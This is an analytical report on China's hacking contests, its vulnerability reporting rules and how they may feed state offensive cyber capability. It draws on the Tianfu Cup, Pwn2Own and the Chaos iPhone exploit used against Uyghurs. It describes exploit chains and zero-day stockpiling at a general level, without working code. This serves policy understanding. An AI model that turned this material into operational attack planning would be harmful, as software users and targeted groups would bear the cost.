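# State-sponsored hacking competitions, vulnerability reporting rules and offensive cyber capability

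## Software flaws, the people who find them and the agencies that want them

A hacking competition is an event at which people break into computer systems with the organisers' permission, for prize money, practice or reputation. Universities, companies and governments hold them in many countries, and China has built the largest system of them. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) counts 129 different Chinese events since 2004, most of them after 2014. Their sponsors include the education ministry, the police, the foreign intelligence service and the military.

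China's government also limits its researchers' freedom to compete abroad, and since 2021 it has required companies doing business in the country to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. The contests, travel limits and reporting rule all concern two scarce things that intelligence services and armed forces want: flaws in widely used software and people good enough to find them. Public evidence covers only parts of the route from a contest or a compulsory report to a state's hackers, and interpreting it requires some idea of what a flaw is worth, to whom, and for how long.

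### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or hardware that an attacker can use to make the product do something its owner did not allow. Programmers introduce flaws by accident, and a flaw can go unnoticed for years. The person who finds one may work for the vendor (the company or project that makes the product and can patch it), a security firm, a criminal group or a government, or may work independently.

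At that point the finder knows of an error but still needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses one or more flaws to break into a system. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the American research organisation RAND, used rarely available data on more than 200 real flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40 percent of them still unknown to the public. The median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, as Federal Times reported in *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

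What happens next depends on whom the finder tells. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud business, found a flaw in Log4j, a component that programs written in Java use to keep a record of their own activity. Millions of users around the world relied on it. Chen told Apache, the organisation that maintains Log4j, and Apache made the flaw public a few weeks later with a patch ready, as Benincasa (2024) recounts in *From World Champions to State Assets*. This is coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the vendor first, and nobody publishes until there is a patch or an agreed deadline has passed. (The Chinese authorities later penalised Alibaba for not having told them.)

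The patch protected users only once they installed it, and many first had to work out where they were running Log4j, because the component is built into other products. Google's threat analysts still advise organisations to keep an inventory of software components for this reason.

An attacker who knows of a flaw has some advantage from its discovery until the last user patches, but the advantage changes over that time. While the vendor is unaware of it, the flaw is a zero-day: no patch exists, and defenders do not know what to look for. After someone reports it, the vendor starts work, but users remain as exposed as before, and anyone else who sees the report learns of a flaw that still works against every copy of the product. China's 48-hour reporting rule lets a ministry see flaws during this interval. Once the patch is out, only users who have not installed it are at risk, but attackers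 who had never heard of the flaw can now find it by comparing the old and new versions, and then build an exploit.

Sources use different terms for the middle of this sequence, which affects the evidence on China. Cary and Benincasa call a flaw an n-day from the moment the vendor learns of it, with "n" standing for the number of days since. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts as a zero-day any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Suppose a vendor learns of a flaw, a government gets a copy of the report, and its hackers attack before the patch is ready. Cary and Benincasa would call that flaw an n-day, but Google would count it as a zero-day. So the usual counts of Chinese zero-days alone cannot distinguish flaws that state hackers discovered from flaws that someone had already reported.

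Defenders have less time to respond to software flaws than they used to. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The average covers only flaws known to have been exploited, and a few long-running secret campaigns can lower it considerably, so the typical flaw may not come under attack a week before its patch.

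Attackers' speed after disclosure is easier to see. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, reports that attackers hit 88 percent of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 within 48 hours of disclosure, and that Chinese groups exploited React2Shell, a critical flaw, within a day. Meanwhile, users' median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of a large annual study of data breaches. A quick attacker who doesn't need to break into a particular organisation can do a lot with n-days alone.

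### One flaw is often not enough

Browser and phone vendors design their products assuming that some part will fail. A browser handles web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few rights over the rest of the machine, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to read the user's files. An attack that uses a sequence of flaws like this is called an exploit chain. MWR Labs (2013) used one to break into Google's Chrome browser at that year's Pwn2Own, an exploit contest in Vancouver, combining a flaw in the browser's page-drawing engine with another in the core of Windows.

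Exploit chains have since grown longer. Charrier and colleagues describe several from 2025 that used three or more flaws. One chain against Android phones first exploited the part of Chrome that draws pages, then graphics software for Qualcomm chips, and finally a driver.

The flaws in an exploit chain need not all be zero-days. In late 2025 Google's analysts obtained an exploit for a SonicWall appliance, a device that lets employees connect to their firm's network from outside. The exploit first forged an administrator's login, using a flaw that SonicWall had patched in January 2025. It then sent the appliance doctored data that made it run the attacker's commands, using a flaw that SonicWall had quietly fixed in March 2024. Only the last step, from limited rights to full control, used a zero-day. The vulnerable service accepted connections only from inside the device, so a remote attacker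 could not use the zero-day on its own, but could combine it with the two older flaws to take full control of an appliance whose owner had not installed the patches.

This makes it hard to judge the value of any single flaw report, because a flaw that looks minor may be the one an attacker needs to complete a chain. One flaw can also be enough by itself, as when attackers sent malformed images to Samsung phones and used a single error in an image-reading component to reach all the photographs and videos on the device.

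### Why stocks run down

In *Sleight of hand*, a study of China's reporting rules, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) compare software flaws to raspberries because both go bad fast. They argue that vendors patch and update so often that even a large store of flaws is soon useless unless someone keeps refilling it.

The RAND data seem at first to contradict the idea that flaws don't stay secret for long. Flaws in that collection stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted some 9.5 years, and two hackers seldom found the same one, according to Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power*.

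What the owner is doing with the flaw explains much of the disagreement. Ablon and Bogart measured how long flaws went without public disclosure. Using a flaw in an attack risks exposing it, because a defender may catch the exploit and tell the vendor. How long the flaw remains useful then depends on how quickly the vendor fixes it.

Chains also stop working sooner than the individual flaws in them. If each secret flaw runs the same risk of exposure every year, an average life of 6.9 years means an owner loses about 13 or 14 percent of the stock annually. A quarter of the stock should survive 9.5 years, which is close to what RAND found. A chain of three flaws breaks when any one of them is patched. If the three risks are independent, the chain's average life is 6.9 divided by 3, or 2.3 years, and the owner loses roughly 35 percent of such chains each year. This is a rough estimate from data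 that end in 2016, before AI systems were finding flaws in quantity, and the real losses today are probably higher.

An agency also cannot tell in advance which firewall or phone it will have to get past, so it wants a stock of flaws that is broad as well as fresh.

Detected attacks show the minimum amount of this stock that gets used. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and traced at least ten to espionage groups with links to China. That was twice the number for 2024 and more than they traced to any other state. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, accounted for more than all the state espionage groups together. Chinese groups also seem to share exploits with each other, so several teams can use the same flaw.

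Besides contests and compulsory reports, hackers could find new flaws by studying stolen source code. In one 2025 campaign, intruders whom Google ties to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. A rise in Chinese zero-day use alone is therefore weak evidence that the contests or the reporting rule caused it.

### Two kinds of contest

In an exploit contest, entrants attack real products with all current updates installed, so they need zero-days. The best-known contest is Pwn2Own. Entrants showed 32 zero-days on the first day of its October 2026 edition in Cork, Ireland, according to *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026). The organisers pay for the exploits and the vendors get the details, much as in a bug bounty, a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws. Anyone who receives the technical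 details can use them in an attack until the patch is out and users have installed it, so it matters a great deal who attends and whom the rules require the winner to tell.

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, takes place on systems the organisers have prepared. In the "Jeopardy" format, teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Each solution reveals a hidden piece of data, the flag, which earns points. In the "attack-defence" format, every team gets an identical set of machines and tries to find the flaws in them, break into its opponents' copies and protect its own. Both formats run on a cyber range, a simulated network closed off from real ones.

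The vendor typically already knows about the flaws used in a CTF, so an intelligence officer who watches one will rarely come away with a zero-day, but will learn which competitors are good. Cary and Benincasa argue that the officer can also learn techniques, since an excellent hacker may need only one step where an average hacker needs three, and anybody who has seen it done can repeat it against real targets. The range also stores a record of how teams attacked and how others responded. Cary and Benincasa think security services could mine these records, but give no example of this happening.

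Of the 54 Chinese contests that recur every year, 51 are classed as CTFs, two as exploit contests and one as a mixture. Nearly all of them therefore serve to train and rank people. Previously unknown flaws come from a very small part of the system and a small number of researchers. Benincasa found that Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the flaws reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023, with a handful of individuals responsible for much of the total.

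### The Chinese agencies

Three of the bodies discussed in this report have offensive missions. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police force and also does domestic intelligence work. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the main civilian foreign intelligence service, and its 13th Bureau runs its own database of software flaws, the CNNVD. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military.

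The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the technology industry and receives the compulsory flaw reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, helped write the 2018 rules on contests and the 2021 rule on reporting. Cary and Benincasa describe MIIT's work as regulation and standard-setting, and do not list the CAC among the bodies with offensive missions. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team, is responsible for defending networks and runs another flaw database, the CNVD.

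The roles of regulator and attacker overlap in the MPS, a police force that sets the rules for contests and also carries out offensive work. The 2021 rule also obliges MIIT to pass the vulnerability reports it receives to the MPS and to CNCERT/CC.

### Main dates

Cary and Benincasa and, separately, Benincasa record most of the events up to 2021.

- **2013:** Blue Lotus, from Tsinghua University, becomes the first Chinese team in the CTF finals at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.
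- **2014:** China's Keen Team wins at Pwn2Own in Vancouver; President Xi Jinping pledges to make China a "cyber powerhouse".
- **2017:** Teams from the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent take nearly 80 percent of Pwn2Own's prize money. Cary and Del Rosso date the police ban on foreign contests to this year; Benincasa says only that it was in place by 2018.
- **June 2018:** The CAC and the MPS issue national rules for contests, which require entrants to disclose flaws to the police and other departments.
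- **November 2018:** The Tianfu Cup, a domestic counterpart to Pwn2Own, opens in Chengdu.
- **September 2021:** The 48-hour reporting duty takes effect.
- **January 2026:** The Tianfu Cup returns after two years' absence, now under the MPS, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*.
- **June 2026:** Qihoo 360 says that its AI model has found 3,432 flaws, 105 of them confirmed by the government, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026).

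## Why China's best hackers stopped competing abroad

Chinese hackers first entered Pwn2Own in 2013, six years after the contest began. By 2017 they were winning most of its prize money, but none took part in 2018. Each Chinese win had brought a flaw closer to being patched. After the teams stopped competing, Western vendors depended on Chinese researchers to report flaws in other ways.

### Four years at Pwn2Own

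Keen Team, the first Chinese winner, came from a Shanghai company led by Wang Qi, a former technical leader at Microsoft's security response centre in China. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) reports that the team broke into the iPhone's software at the contest's mobile edition in Tokyo in 2013, then into Apple's Safari browser and Adobe Flash in Vancouver in 2014. One member, Chen Liang, claimed he prepared by locking himself in a rented room for two months to analyse code.

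Larger companies soon followed. Qihoo 360, which makes antivirus software, sent its first team in 2015. The internet company Tencent competed alongside Keen Team that year and then absorbed it. Benincasa's figures for the Vancouver contest, with percentages rounded down, are these:

| Year | Total prize money | Won by Chinese teams | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $850,000 | $115,000 | 13% |
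| 2015 | $557,000 | $235,000 | 42% |
| 2016 | $460,000 | $315,000 | 68% |
| 2017 | $833,000 | $665,000 | 79% |

In a first for the contest, one of Qihoo 360's entries in 2017 escaped from a virtual machine onto the real computer running it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that is supposed to confine whatever runs on it. The team chained together flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, the core of Windows, and VMware Workstation, which ran the virtual machine. The demonstration took 90 seconds and earned $105,000, according to Childs (2017), who wrote *The Results* for the organisers.

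Five teams from Qihoo 360, Tencent and a smaller Beijing firm, Chaitin, took 172 of the 196 points awarded that year. (Benincasa gives Chinese teams all top five places, but Childs's final standings list Richard Zhu, who competed alone, in fourth.) Childs told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese companies won the overall title, "Master of Pwn", at every competition from the title's creation in 2016 until they stopped taking part.

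### Zhou Hongyi's argument

Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, turned against foreign contests the same year his company's team won in Vancouver. He told the Chinese news site Sina that success at such events was "imaginary" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in 9to5Mac, 2021). LINE Today's *Tianfu Cup brings together China's best hackers* quotes him calling flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay inside China". According to Benincasa, Zhou went further at a Chinese security conference in September 2017, describing flaws as key weapons in an inevitable cyber war.

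The argument depends on the fact that once a contest gives a vendor the details of a zero-day, the flaw is soon useless to everybody, including China's own agencies. Others in the industry agreed. Wei Xingguo, chief technology officer of the Hangzhou security company MoreSec, compared a ban on competing abroad to American export limits on some security algorithms, and said that if cybersecurity is a battlefield, "then loopholes are munitions".

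But Chinese ministries, companies and citizens also use Windows and iPhones. If a flaw is kept secret in China, their machines remain vulnerable too, and a foreign agency or a criminal may find the flaw independently. So Zhou's policy makes sense for a state that expects to gain more from attacking with a flaw than it loses by leaving its own users exposed. In the RAND data, two hackers seldom found the same flaw, which would have been a reason to keep flaws secret in 2017, before AI systems were also used to find them.

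Zhou sat on a political advisory body to the government, and Insurance Journal reports that the criticism "didn't go unnoticed". The restriction followed within months, but officials may already have been planning it, so this evidence doesn't show that Zhou caused it.

### What the press reported

The firmest evidence is a firsthand account from Chaitin, which had finished third in 2017. A representative said the Chinese government had told the company at the end of that year not to take part in international hacking competitions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* (March 2018).

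Pwn2Own's organisers confirmed that Chinese competitors were absent, but not exactly which rule kept them away. CyberScoop's *China's government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences* quotes Brian Gorenc, who ran the contest, as citing "regulatory changes in some countries that no longer allow participation" in exploit contests and CTFs, and a spokesperson as saying that this meant China. The organisers used weaker wording in an email to the South China Morning Post, writing that the changes "no longer encourage" participation. Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CyberScoop that people had heard they could not attend or report flaws to third parties, but could still report or sell them to vendors. CyberScoop also contacted ten Chinese researchers, but few replied, and most declined to comment.

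Later accounts describe the ban as a law but date it differently. In The Record's interview *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, Dakota Cary says the government and the MPS passed regulations in 2017 that stopped researchers from leaving China to compete. Benincasa dates the ban to 2018. Neither quotes a text published before the March 2018 contest. Both dates are consistent with officials privately instructing companies in late 2017 and outsiders noticing when the teams did not appear in Vancouver.

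Fear of arrest may also have kept some people at home. CyberScoop notes that in 2017 the FBI arrested a Chinese security expert attending a conference in the United States. But this fear would not explain Chaitin's account, and Pwn2Own took place in Canada.

Analysts disagreed about what the government wanted. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thought that keeping talent at home would make China better at cyberattacks. *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, adds a commercial motive: if fewer skilled people examine Western software, it becomes less secure, and Beijing has another reason to tell Chinese companies to buy domestic products.

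### The notice of June 2018

The written rules appeared after the teams had already gone missing. On 5 June 2018 the MPS and the office of the commission that oversees the CAC issued a notice on cybersecurity competitions, which they published that September. There are two full English translations, one by Creemers and Triolo (2018), in *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*, and one from a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*. The notice opens with complaints about commercialisation and competitors chasing money, and most of its seven clauses concern contests inside China:

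1. Contests must put security and benefit to society first, and organisers may not use them for commercial hype. The translations differ on large prizes. In CSET's version organisers may not use them to attract entrants; in Creemers and Triolo's they "should not".
2. Organisers should build up prestigious contests, and hold events for young people and for those who work in security.
3. Flaws that come to light during a contest and may endanger national security or the public interest must go promptly to the police and other departments, and the vendor must hear of them too. Nobody may publish or pass on the technical details without authorisation.
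4. At foreign contests, entrants may not give foreign organisations or individuals information about flaws that may endanger China's national security or the public interest. People and organisations working on major state or military projects must report to the police when they take part in such contests.
5. A contest that uses words such as "China", "national" or "global" in its name needs the agreement of the cyberspace authorities.
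6. Government departments may not organise or support commercial contests.
7. Departments should encourage contests that serve the public interest, and reward people who do exceptionally well in them.

The notice does not impose a general travel ban, since its fourth clause sets conditions for Chinese entrants at foreign contests. It does not require police approval either. CSET's introduction mentions approval for people on state and military projects, but its translation of the clause requires them only to report, and Creemers and Triolo's translation has them report "for filing". The police could still use such a report to stop somebody from travelling. The notice contains no penalties.

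For an exploit contest, however, the fourth clause comes close to a ban. A winner has to give the foreign organiser a working zero-day in a product such as Windows, and Chinese officials could easily decide that a serious flaw in software so common in China endangers national security. CTFs avoid this problem because contestants attack systems that the organisers have prepared. Chinese teams kept reaching the CTF finals at DEF CON up to 2023, according to Benincasa, even though Gorenc had named CTFs among the events closed to them. Officials seem to have enforced whatever they told companies in 2017 mainly at contests where participants would hand over real flaws.

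The third clause is also less strict than some descriptions of it. It requires entrants to tell both the police and the vendor, without setting an order or a deadline, whereas Insurance Journal reports that entrants in Chinese contests must tell the government first. If entrants obey the clause, the police still learn of every dangerous flaw from a domestic contest, quite possibly before a patch exists.

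### What changed at the contests

Some of the work moved to domestic channels, as Chaitin's response shows. According to Benincasa, the company publicly committed to sending flaws to the CNNVD, the MSS's vulnerability database, and in 2018 started its own CTF in Beijing. From that November, exploit teams could compete at the Tianfu Cup.

Pwn2Own's yearly prize pool grew during the Chinese absence, although Segal had predicted that a long absence would seriously weaken the foreign competitions. The pool never exceeded $850,000 between 2014 and 2017, but ranged from $1 million to $2 million between 2018 and 2023. However, nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel in 2022 or 2023, which ended a 15-year run of attempts on Apple products.

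Benincasa attributes this to the absence of Chinese teams, and thinks that far likelier than the phones having become unbreakable. Another possible explanation is the price of exploits. Around 2018, companies that resell exploits to governments were paying up to $1.5 million for a reliable way to break into an iPhone remotely, according to MERICS, and a hacker with such an exploit had little reason to take it to a contest. The timing also counts against a simple link, because the attempts did not stop until four years after the Chinese teams left.

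Outsiders could no longer see what the Chinese teams could do. Childs told Insurance Journal that there is now "a veil on the front side", so outsiders see the results of Chinese research only when someone uses them against a real target.

### Did the reports to vendors dry up?

Chinese researchers who stopped competing in Vancouver could still report flaws to companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Cary told The Record that they continued to sell and report flaws through bug bounties after 2017. The 48-hour reporting rule of 2021 was a more serious threat to that practice. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for the rule's effect in its 2022 study *Dragon Tails*.

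Vendors usually credit the finder of a flaw when they publish a patch. Stewart Scott and colleagues counted the credits that five vendors (Apple, Microsoft, VMware, Red Hat and F5) gave to Chinese companies and found little change after the rule, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*. F5 and VMware credited no Chinese companies before or after the rule. Apple and Red Hat tended to credit more of them. Only Microsoft's count fell sharply, from 59 credited flaws in one month to 11 in the next.

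SC Media dates that drop to July 2020, when it says China announced the law, but the government published the rules in July 2021. Either SC Media has the year wrong, or the drop came a year too early for the rules to have caused it. Even if the drop was in July 2021, the link would be doubtful, because researchers are credited only when a patch is released, often 30 to 90 days after they report the vulnerability. A drop in the month of the announcement would therefore reflect what researchers did before they heard about the law. Scott said it might be too early to detect an effect.

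If the fall did come in 2020, other causes explain it better. In May of that year, the United States put Qihoo 360, until then the largest Chinese contributor of vulnerability reports to Microsoft, on its export blacklist. Benincasa thinks American sanctions and researchers changing employers probably explain why Qihoo 360 and Tencent reported much less from 2021 onward. Sanctions can reduce the number of flaws credited to a company even if its researchers find as many as before, so counting credits by company cannot separate the effect of a Chinese rule from that of American sanctions.

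Researchers might also have kept reporting anonymously. The Register's *China's infosec researchers obeyed Beijing and stopped reporting vulns … or did they?* describes Atlantic Council work that suggests this, with a sharp fall in Chinese reports and a matching rise in reports from unknown sources. That is hard to reconcile with SC Media's account of little change, unless it mostly describes Microsoft.

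Benincasa's larger count offers some evidence that Chinese researchers did not switch to anonymous reporting in large numbers. It covers reports to Microsoft and to Google's Android up to 2023, and to Apple up to January 2022. The Apple figures come from the *Dragon Tails* data, so they are not an independent check on that study. A large switch should have raised the anonymous share of reports, but that share fell from 23 percent in 2017–2020 to 7 percent in 2021–2023 at Microsoft, and from 38 to 34 percent at Apple. The count probably misses some Chinese reports, because researchers can use pseudonyms and Benincasa classed uncertain cases as non-Chinese.

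The number of identifiably Chinese reports did not fall either. Android received about 19 a month throughout, while Microsoft's monthly average rose from 18 to 22 and Apple's from 6 to 11. China's share of the reports to Microsoft still dropped from over 25 percent to 18 percent because reports from the rest of the world grew faster. These figures imply that Microsoft's total rose from roughly 70 reports a month to 120. These counts cannot show whether researchers, or their employers, now hold back the best flaws and report the rest.

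### A handful of people

A small number of people also did much of the work behind these averages. Between 2017 and 2020, Qihoo 360's teams supplied almost 70 percent of the Chinese reports to Android, 60 percent of those to Microsoft and 31 percent of those to Apple, according to Benincasa. Qihoo had at least 19 research teams, but only a few contributed much, and one person often dominated those. Guang Gong submitted nearly all of one team's Android flaws, and Mingjian Zhou contributed to over 60 percent of another's.

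The clearest case is Yuki Chen, a core member of 360 Vulcan, the Qihoo team that competed at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017. After the restriction, the team concentrated on Microsoft's products, and Chen accounted for 68 percent of its reports to Microsoft. In 2020 Chen left with several colleagues to found Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo's reports to Microsoft dropped sharply, and Cyber Kunlun supplied over 40 percent of all Chinese reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023. Chen was responsible for 62 percent of Cyber Kunlun's reports, or about a quarter of the Chinese total and more than 4 percent of all reports Microsoft received worldwide.

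Zinuo Han's job changes had a similar effect on Android vulnerability reporting. Han had found more than half of the flaws that one Qihoo team reported to Google, then moved briefly to Alibaba and on to the phone maker OPPO. Qihoo's reports declined, and by the end of 2023 OPPO was the largest Chinese contributor to Android.

This makes monthly counts of Chinese reports hard to interpret, because a single resignation can look like the effect of a law. It also means that officials enforcing the travel restriction needed the cooperation of only three companies, rather than thousands of people, to keep Chinese entrants out of Pwn2Own. However, bounty credits record only the flaws that researchers chose to report, and the people who secretly find flaws for the state may be a different and larger group.

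### GeekCon and the contests that remained open

Keen Team also founded its own contest, GeekPwn, in 2014, modelled on Pwn2Own but aimed at smart devices. Wang Qi's security company DarkNavy organises the contest, now called GeekCon. At the October 2023 final in Shanghai, six of the 93 teams that had entered tried to break into phones and cars. Sixth Tone's *White Hat, Black Hat* describes masked hackers who had 20 minutes to unlock an SUV and drive it away. The organisers had also disguised the car because the flaw was not yet public. First prize was 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), a fifteenth of what Qihoo's virtual-machine escape had earned in Vancouver.

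GeekCon has held events overseas too. In 2024 a separate body, GeekCon International, organised an international contest with demonstrations of attacks on real products, according to Techgoondu's *Unveiling cyber secrets to fortify digital systems at GeekCon 2024* (2024). Chinese hackers could therefore still help run an exploit contest abroad and attack real products before an audience at home.

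There is little evidence that Chinese hackers have demonstrated zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, at contests abroad since then. In May 2025 Childs still described Chinese teams as absent from Pwn2Own. An unofficial copy of GEEKCON's website lists 2025 editions in Dubai and Shanghai, with Yunfan Zhan of DarkNavy in third place for using zero-days to break into several hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to people's cryptocurrency. It is unclear which city Zhan competed in. If it was Dubai, a Chinese researcher has again shown zero-days at a contest abroad, though at one that Chinese hackers founded.

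## The Tianfu Cup and what happened to the exploits shown there

The Tianfu Cup opened in November 2018 in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, eight months after Chinese teams did not appear at the Vancouver contest. It let them keep earning prize money for zero-days without leaving the country. Its early editions are the best material for tracing a flaw from a Chinese contest to an attack, because the press reported which products were hacked and when. Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft could compare that record with what attackers were using.

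### From target list to payment

The Cup copies Pwn2Own's format. The organisers list products and prizes, and teams prepare exploits for the products they choose and run them at the event. Every team has to use original vulnerabilities, according to *TianFu Cup 2021*, a page by STAR Labs, a Singapore security firm that competed that year. How far an attack must get depends on the product. In 2026, entrants attacking a phone had to run code remotely and then reach the kernel, the core of the operating system, while those attacking a browser had to break out of the sandbox, according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*.

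Security and technology companies ran the contest until at least 2023. Benincasa counts 17 main organisers that year, among them Huawei, Qihoo 360, Cyber Kunlun, Sangfor and Qi An Xin, which split from Qihoo 360 in 2019. Some also entered teams, and Sangfor's came third. Most of the sponsors also report software flaws to the MSS's vulnerability database. One sponsor, Topsec, has trained the Chinese military, and Benincasa links it to several espionage campaigns, including the 2015 hack of the American insurer Anthem.

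Winning teams share their prize money across their organisation, including with their superiors. In 2019 one participant complained online that teams breaking the same product also had to split its prize equally. A team could therefore use up several valuable exploits on a popular target for little money. A source told Benincasa that large companies such as Qihoo 360 also limit their many researchers to a handful of teams, so talented people miss out on both income and recognition. These researchers have few alternatives because foreign contests are closed to them.

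The 2018 notice on contests requires entrants to report dangerous flaws to both the police and the vendor. Cary told Insurance Journal that in practice this meant the flaws "were passed to the state for use in operations". Vendors also hear about at least some of them. VMware had fixed a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup by 23 November 2018, within days of the event. In 2025 a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the country's reporting rules "explicitly support" giving flaws directly to vendors, including foreign ones.

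Both accounts can be true, because the police can pass on a flaw that the vendor also knows about, and an exploit for it will work until users install the patch. It is less clear who learns of a flaw first, or whether the police receive a written description or the exploit itself, which would save an agency the work of building one.

### The editions from 2018 to 2026

The figures up to 2023 come from Benincasa's report, and the 2026 figures come from VPNCentral. They show the amounts offered, except for the 2021 figure of $1.9 million, which is what the organisers paid out.

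| Edition | Products on the list or broken | Prize money | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | iPhone X, Safari, Chrome, Edge, Microsoft Office | $1 million | Winners, products broken, main prizes |
| 2019 | Chrome, Edge, Adobe Reader, VMware ESXi, D-Link routers | $500,000 | Winners, products broken, main prizes |
| 2020 | iPhone 11 Pro, Galaxy S20, Windows 10, Chrome, Firefox, VMware ESXi | $1.2 million | Winners, products broken, main prizes |
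| 2021 | iPhone 13 Pro, Windows 10, Microsoft Exchange, Chrome, Safari, VMware products | $1.9 million | Winners, products broken, main prizes |
| 2022 | No contest (Covid-19) | | |
| 2023 | Windows 11, Chrome, VMware ESXi, and many more Chinese products | $1.4 million | Top three teams and their prizes; website in Chinese only |
| 2024, 2025 | No contest | | |
| January 2026 | iPhone 17, Windows 11, Chrome, Palo Alto security products, WeChat, AI platforms | 1 million yuan (about $140,000) | Target list, until the organisers removed it; no results |

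Qihoo 360's teams won the first three editions. In 2021 Cyber Kunlun, which former Qihoo researchers had just founded, took first place and $654,500. The Pangu Team, a group of iPhone specialists, won that year's largest single prize, $300,000, for taking over an iPhone 13 Pro after its user clicked one link.

The 2021 Tianfu Cup was probably the strongest. Winnona DeSombre, in an analysis that Benincasa cites, counted 30 successful exploits against important American software, 40 percent more than at Pwn2Own that year. J. D. Work, a cybersecurity analyst, compared the practical value of this collection of exploits to that of tools a Western government had used in critical counter-terrorism operations.

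Foreigners also took part in the Cup. STAR Labs, a Singapore company, sent two researchers, Billy Jheng Bing-Jhong and Muhammad Alifa Ramdhan, who twice broke QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, and won the prize for best demonstration. If the police applied the 2018 notice to every entry, they also received the flaws that these researchers had found.

The target list in 2021 included some Chinese products, such as a Xiaomi phone and an electric car, but nobody tried to break them because the prizes were too low. By 2023 it included many more, among them the office suite WPS and Qi An Xin's own browser. Benincasa links this to the government's instruction to state-owned companies to replace Western office software by 2027. In the year after September 2022, tenders from state bodies to switch to Chinese equipment rose from 119 to 235. Testing the replacements before everybody depends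 on them is an ordinary defensive reason to hold such a contest.

Despite the turn to Chinese products, the top prizes still went to exploits against Western ones. The winning team, from the financial technology company Ant Group, broke Windows 11, Chrome and VMware ESXi as well as WPS. It earned $340,000, the second team $100,000 and Sangfor's team $30,000. The organisers probably paid out much less than the $1.4 million on offer, since using it up would have taken at least 31 more winning teams if no lower-placed team won more than Sangfor's. In 2021 the top three teams alone collected about $1.57 million.

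After two years without a contest, the MPS announced on 16 January 2026 that the Cup would take place on 29 and 30 January. Briefly's summary of a SecurityWeek report describes a website that only visitors inside China could open, and public material that later disappeared. Researchers obtained the target list before the organisers removed it. According to ThreatCluster's *China's Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Returns with Reduced Rewards* (2026), Bloomberg reported the revival on 11 February, 12 days after the event ended. No results have appeared. VPNCentral asserts that they are classified and that nobody notified the vendors, but gives no evidence for either claim.

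### The iPhone exploit called Chaos

The largest prize in 2018, $200,000, went to Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 for Chaos, an iPhone exploit chain. It started in the Safari browser and took control of even the newest, most up-to-date phones, according to Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*, an extract from a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review.

Attackers were soon using the same exploit. *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* (Schneier, 2019) explains that they had broken into a small number of websites and set them to attack any iPhone that visited. Opening the page was enough to infect the phone. Google's researchers discovered the sites and in August 2019 published an analysis of five exploit chains, one of which matched Chaos. Apple replied the following month that the attack had been "narrowly focused" on websites with content related to the Uyghurs,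 according to The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy*. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in China and a common target of espionage.

It matters whether the attacks began before Apple's patch, because any competent group could have rebuilt the exploit from the patch without help from anyone at the contest. Zhao suggested to MIT Technology Review that this was the likelier explanation. But Threatpost points out that both Google and Apple had documented use before the patch. Apple said the attacks lasted about two months. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits To Wield* (2021) dates this period from immediately after Zhao's win in November 2018 to Apple's fix.

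Benincasa dates that fix to January 2019, while Schneier says Apple patched the flaws on 7 February. Both dates are probably right, because Google had found five chains and the February update may have closed flaws in a different one. Whichever date is right for Chaos, attackers had it for weeks while iPhone owners had no way to protect themselves. Apple and Google had examined the technical evidence directly, and Apple had little to gain by agreeing that its customers had been exposed, so their account deserves more weight than Zhao's guess.

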